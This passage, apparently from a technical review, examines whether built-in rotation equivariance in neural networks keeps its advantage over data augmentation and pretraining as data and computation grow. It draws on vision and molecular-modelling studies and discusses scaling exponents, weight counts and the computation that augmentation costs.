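The pattern extends to another architecture. Hölzl and colleagues compared a rotation-equivariant vision transformer with a standard one and found an average gain of 10.54 points. The gain fell by 6.33 points per tenfold increase in data, or by 9.90 points when FGVC-Aircraft was excluded. It therefore seems to shrink with more data, but the rate is uncertain.

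Rotation augmentation lowered the standard network's accuracy by 7.71 points on average. The drop was 13 points on FGVC-Aircraft but less than one on Food-101 and PCam. Most validation photographs are upright, so learning to recognise sideways aircraft uses up training and capacity without directly improving the score.

### The symmetry of the images did not predict the gain

Structural priors may help simply because they match the data. If so, rotation equivariance should help most where all orientations are equally common. To test this, Hölzl and colleagues trained a small classifier to tell original images from randomly turned ones. An accuracy of 50% means the classifier could not detect the original orientation. The highest achievable accuracy is 87.5%, because a quarter of the random turns are by 0° and leave the image unchanged.

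The classifier scored 50.2% on PCam, a set of microscope images of tissue, and 87.6% on FGVC-Aircraft, the highest possible score allowing for sampling error. But equivariance improved performance by only 1.85 points on PCam, compared with 27.87 on FGVC-Aircraft, and the symmetry score did not predict the gain across the nine datasets. Nine datasets are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, and PCam is the largest of them, which could hide a benefit from its symmetry. The aircraft result is still surprising, because rotation invariance should save no data when every image is upright.

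This may be because the network was equivariant but not invariant. Its final layer receives the features for the four orientations separately and can weight them differently. When images were rotated by a quarter turn, only 69% of its predictions stayed the same, hardly more than the standard network's 66%. The equivariant network's advantage therefore can't have come mainly from treating all orientations of an image alike.

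It may instead have come from reusing filters across orientations. An upright photograph of an aircraft contains edges and curves at many angles, and a filter shared between four orientations can learn from all of them, just as a convolutional filter learns from every position. This explanation is plausible but untested. One difficulty is that PCam was also the most symmetric dataset when Hölzl and colleagues scored small patches instead of whole images.

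A version whose output cannot change when the image is turned by 90° averaged 4.97 points less than the equivariant version but 5.3 points more than the standard network. On SUN397, which contains scenes such as beaches and kitchens, it scored eight points lower than the standard network, perhaps because knowing which way is up helps to identify a scene.

"Matching the data" can mean at least three things: that the label doesn't depend on orientation, that all orientations are equally common, or that the same local features are useful in every orientation. The last seems to matter most here. Even a constraint that matches the data well brings a large gain only when there is too little data to learn the structure without it.

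### Whether fewer weights explain the gain

The equivariant network has a sixth as many weights, so it might simply have less room to overfit. Hölzl and colleagues give three reasons to doubt this:

- The equivariant and invariant versions have the same number of weights, but their accuracies differ by 4.97 points.
- Rotation augmentation, which should also regularise, made the standard network worse.
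- When they used a much smaller ConvNeXt, called Atto, the gain from equivariance fell from 11.84 points to 4.80.

The first two show that the number of weights is not the whole explanation, but they do not show how much it contributes. The third could support either side. Hölzl and colleagues take it as a hint that larger equivariant networks would gain even more. But a smaller standard network also has less room to overfit, so the constraint would have less overfitting to correct. A comparison with a false constraint of the same size, such as sharing filters between the wrong angles, would have tested the explanation more directly.

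On each dataset, the equivariant network also had a learning rate about three times as high as the other network's, while their weight decay strength was the same. D'Angelo and colleagues found that test error depends mainly on the product of learning rate and weight decay strength, so some of the gain could come from better-tuned regularisation.

### Pretraining as a substitute for structure

Pretraining on over a million ImageNet photographs raised the standard network's average accuracy from 57.3% to 84.5%, and the equivariant network's from 67.5% to 81.6%. The equivariant network led by 10.26 points without pretraining but trailed by 2.84 points with it. Pretraining improved the standard network's accuracy by 27 points, far more than equivariance had.

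Part of the deficit comes from CIFAR-100, where the equivariant network did worse with pretraining (62.5%) than without it (75.7%). It made 30 passes through CIFAR-100 after pretraining but 150 from scratch, so the shorter schedule may not have suited it. Without CIFAR-100, the average deficit is 2.26 points.

Pretraining helped the standard network most on the datasets where equivariance had helped most, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Hölzl and colleagues conclude that pretraining and equivariance supply much the same thing. This makes sense, because a network trained on a million photographs has probably learned to detect edges at every angle. But the correlation overstates the similarity, because both gains are measured from the standard network's accuracy without pretraining. Both can therefore be large on a dataset where that accuracy is low, such as FGVC-Aircraft.

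An equivariant network with 8.4 million weights may be too small to learn as much from ImageNet as a standard network with 50.3 million, so the reversal also doesn't show that the constraint became harmful. Comparing pretrained networks with equal numbers of weights would help to separate the two explanations.

Adding symmetry after pretraining doesn't seem to work well either. *Tunable Soft Equivariance with Guarantees* (2026) found that changing the weights of pretrained vision networks to make them fully equivariant lowered their accuracy, because the constraint removed features the networks had learned to use.

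### Studies in which the advantage lasts

On physics problems, the advantage of built-in symmetry has sometimes persisted at the largest scales tested. *Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) compared a standard transformer with one that is equivariant to rotations, reflections and shifts in space, using training budgets of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. In simulations of colliding objects, the networks had to predict an object's position at one moment from its positions at two others.

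With practically unlimited data and the best model size for each budget C, the fitted errors were

standard: 1.03/C^0.268  
equivariant: 0.14/C^0.236

The standard network's error is 2.3 times the equivariant network's at the smallest budget and 1.8 times at the largest. To match the equivariant network, the standard network would need about 21 times as much computation at the smallest budget and 9 times as much at the largest.

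Taken literally, the formulas imply that the standard network would catch up at about 10²⁷ operations. But the 95% intervals for the two exponents overlap almost completely, so the results are also consistent with a constant advantage. Brehmer and colleagues make no claim beyond the range they tested.

They also varied the number of distinct training examples at a fixed budget of 10¹⁸ operations. The equivariant network's lead grew as the data became scarcer. Randomly rotating and shifting the examples closed that gap when training repeated them thousands of times. When there was enough data to use each example only once, this augmentation made no difference and the equivariant network stayed ahead. Augmentation therefore let the non-equivariant network learn from as few examples as the equivariant one, but not with as little computation.

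Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found that the advantage of built-in structure grows with scale. They trained networks to predict a molecule's energy and the force on each of its atoms, using 34 million molecules, each seen once, and models that fit on a single 40 GB GPU. They fitted the error as a power of the data or computation, where a larger exponent means that the error falls faster.

| Network | Geometric features | Exponent for data | Exponent for computation | Extra computation to halve the error |
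|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain message passing | Raw coordinates, no rotation symmetry | 0.31 | 0.142 | 132-fold |
| EGNN | Symmetric, vectors | 0.39 | 0.173 | 55-fold |
| GemNet-OC | Symmetric, distances and angles | 0.50 | 0.255 | 15-fold |
| eSEN | Symmetric, detailed directional features | 0.75 | 0.403 | 5.6-fold |

The ratio of the plain network's error to eSEN's grows by a factor of 1.8 with each tenfold increase in computation. The networks ranked in the same order when computation was measured by training time instead of arithmetic operations.

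They conclude that symmetry matters more at larger scales, but most of the difference in their table seems to come from how well each network describes the geometry of the atoms. Adding symmetry to the plain network raises the computation exponent by 0.03, while going from EGNN to eSEN raises it by 0.23, even though EGNN, GemNet-OC and eSEN all respect rotations exactly. eSEN's exponent also improved when they gave it more detailed directional features.

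Theory also predicts only a small gain from rotation symmetry. Thirty atoms have 90 coordinates, and the symmetry makes only three of them redundant. In Tahmasebi and Jegelka's formula with smoothness s = 8, this raises the exponent for how fast error falls with more data from 0.151 to 0.155. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh acknowledge that removing a few dimensions can't account for what they observed.

They also tried augmentation and a soft constraint. When they trained the plain network 100 times on 1% of the data, it overfitted, and augmentation restored the exponent to about 0.14 but no higher. The soft constraint, a penalty for breaking the symmetry, also left the exponent unchanged. It required evaluating five rotated copies of each molecule, so training took six times as much computation, and at equal computation the error was about 29% higher.

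The exponent alone doesn't determine which network is better at a given size. In the collision study, the standard transformer had a slightly larger exponent but higher error at every budget. *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (2026), a tutorial, adds that a network whose error falls faster with data is not necessarily more accurate on small datasets.

Models with built-in symmetry also did better in two other studies. In *Probing Equivariance and Symmetry Breaking in Convolutional Networks*, Vadgama, Islam and colleagues (2025) compared models that differ mainly in their constraints. On tasks where the symmetry fits, the more constrained models did better, and making the others larger did not fully close the gap. In *Rotational equivariance and locality in data-driven subgrid-scale closures*, McConkey, Balla and colleagues (2026) modelled the effect of small eddies on turbulent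 flow. An equivariant network that takes in neighbouring points had about half as many weights as its counterpart trained with data augmentation, but did better on every generalisation test.

### Molecular models without built-in symmetry

Some of the most successful molecular models have nevertheless dropped built-in rotation symmetry. The best known is AlphaFold 3, a 2024 model that predicts the structures of proteins and the molecules they bind to. According to Brehmer and colleagues, its developers found no benefit from an equivariant architecture and used augmentation instead.

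Kreiman, Bai and colleagues (2025) went further in *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors*. They gave atom types and coordinates to an almost unmodified language-model transformer, without the graph that most molecular networks use to connect atoms within a fixed distance of each other. With a billion weights, its accuracy was competitive with that of a 6-million-weight eSEN trained on the same four million molecules with the same number of arithmetic operations. It also ran faster, because current hardware and software suit transformers.

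The transformer had learned some of the missing structure. In its early layers, the influence of one atom on another fell roughly with the square of the distance between them and dropped off at 6 to 12 ångströms, close to the cut-off that designers usually build in. When Kreiman and colleagues rotated a molecule, the predicted forces turned with it almost exactly (the average cosine similarity was above 0.99).

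This shows that a general-purpose network can match a particular structured one at equal computation, but structure could still help at that budget. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found that model size and data should grow together, so 6 million weights may not have been the best size for eSEN.

Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*, provide stronger evidence. Their network, PET, keeps the graph but learns rotation symmetry from augmented data. A version with 730 million weights had an F1 score of 0.924 at identifying stable materials, compared with 0.925 for eSEN. A version with 190 million weights, trained on molecules, had lower energy errors than eSEN on all seven test sets and lower force errors on five. It needed three times as many passes through the data, but each pass took less computation, and they estimate that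 the total was about the same.

PET's results therefore seem to contradict Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's prediction of a widening gap. The difference may come from the unconstrained networks. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh used a basic message-passing network because the transformers they tried were unstable at scale, while PET uses a transformer within each atom's neighbourhood. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's exponent for "no symmetry" may therefore partly reflect a weak architecture.

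### Which symmetries data can replace

Bigi and colleagues estimate how hard each symmetry is to learn by counting the transformed copies of a structure that would cover it at a resolution of 0.1 ångströms:

- Mirror inversion needs two copies.
- Rotation needs about 20,000, because an atom 4 ångströms from the centre can lie anywhere on a sphere with an area of 201 square ångströms.
- Shifts within a repeating cell 10 ångströms wide need about a million.
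- Reordering 30 neighbouring atoms needs 30!, or about 10³².

This is why PET learns rotations and inversions but builds in shifts and reordering. Even Brehmer and colleagues' standard transformer treats its inputs as an unordered set. Many comparisons described as structure against no structure therefore test only rotations, and provide little evidence about whether data could replace the other built-in structure.

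The count is probably too pessimistic, since a network doesn't have to see every transformation. In one experiment, Kreiman and colleagues gave the atoms an artificial order. Shuffling the atoms afterwards changed the predicted energy by less than 5% of the model's usual error, even though training could have covered only a tiny fraction of the possible orders.

### Examples, computation and final accuracy

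Augmentation can often replace the examples that a built-in symmetry would save, but it takes more computation. *Efficient Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026) calculates how many rotated copies are needed for models that are polynomials in the atomic positions. For exact rotation symmetry, the number grows at least with the cube of the polynomial's degree, so doubling the degree requires at least eight times as many copies. With randomly rotated copies, reducing the remaining asymmetry tenfold requires a hundred times as many.

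If researchers train all networks for the same number of passes, this difference in computation can look like a difference in final accuracy. *Symmetry-Informed Deep Learning for Electromagnetic Scattering* (2026) found that equivariant networks kept an advantage over augmented ones even on large datasets. In a much longer training run, the augmented networks' error moved closer to that of the equivariant networks, but closing the gap completely would have taken an extremely large number of passes.

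Using fewer arithmetic operations doesn't always make a network faster. Hölzl and colleagues' equivariant network used 37% fewer operations per image than the standard one, but trained only about 5% faster. At prediction time it initially ran at less than half the standard network's speed, and matched it only after they reorganised the calculations. In Brehmer and colleagues' study, networks with the same nominal number of operations could differ tenfold in training time, enough to cancel much of the equivariant network's advantage. *A Unified Framework for Vision Transformers Equivariant to Discrete Subgroups of O(2)* (2026) repeats an argument that equivariance should save computation in large networks, but found no such saving in its own networks of up to half a million weights.

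Final accuracy can suffer even when the symmetry is exactly true, because a practical network may not be able to represent every symmetric function. Equivariant networks describe directions with a series of increasingly fine angular patterns, and the computation required grows so steeply that designers cut the series short. *Unconstrained learning of equivariant atomistic properties* (Abbott, Pegolo and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect of this on slightly distorted gold crystals. Networks with a short series could not fit the finest parts of the target. They could fit some intermediate parts by combining coarser patterns, but on new structures their predictions of those parts were often no better than predicting zero. A network with the full series did not have this problem. So the claim that a true constraint does not reduce accuracy holds only if the architecture imposes no other constraint.

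PET has no such limit. Abbott and colleagues used it to predict electron densities and magnetic properties of molecules, and it matched or beat published reference models while using less compute per prediction. Larger versions were more accurate and closer to symmetric.

Learned symmetry is still only approximate. *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials* (2026) scored molecular models on how exactly their predictions respect rotations. Models with built-in symmetry scored above 0.98, while those without it, including PET, scored close to zero. The remaining asymmetry hardly matters in most applications. Bigi and colleagues averaged PET's predictions over many rotations, which significantly changed only one of their five measures on materials.

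The largest differences appear on inputs unlike the training data. *Certified World Models* (2026) trained networks on orientations within a 50° range and tested them around the full circle. The largest unconstrained network, with 56 times as many weights as the equivariant one, was more accurate within the 50° range, but outside that range its error was 10 to 155 times the equivariant network's. Augmenting the training data with rotations around the full circle closed the gap, but augmentation, like an equivariant design, requires knowing the symmetry in advance.
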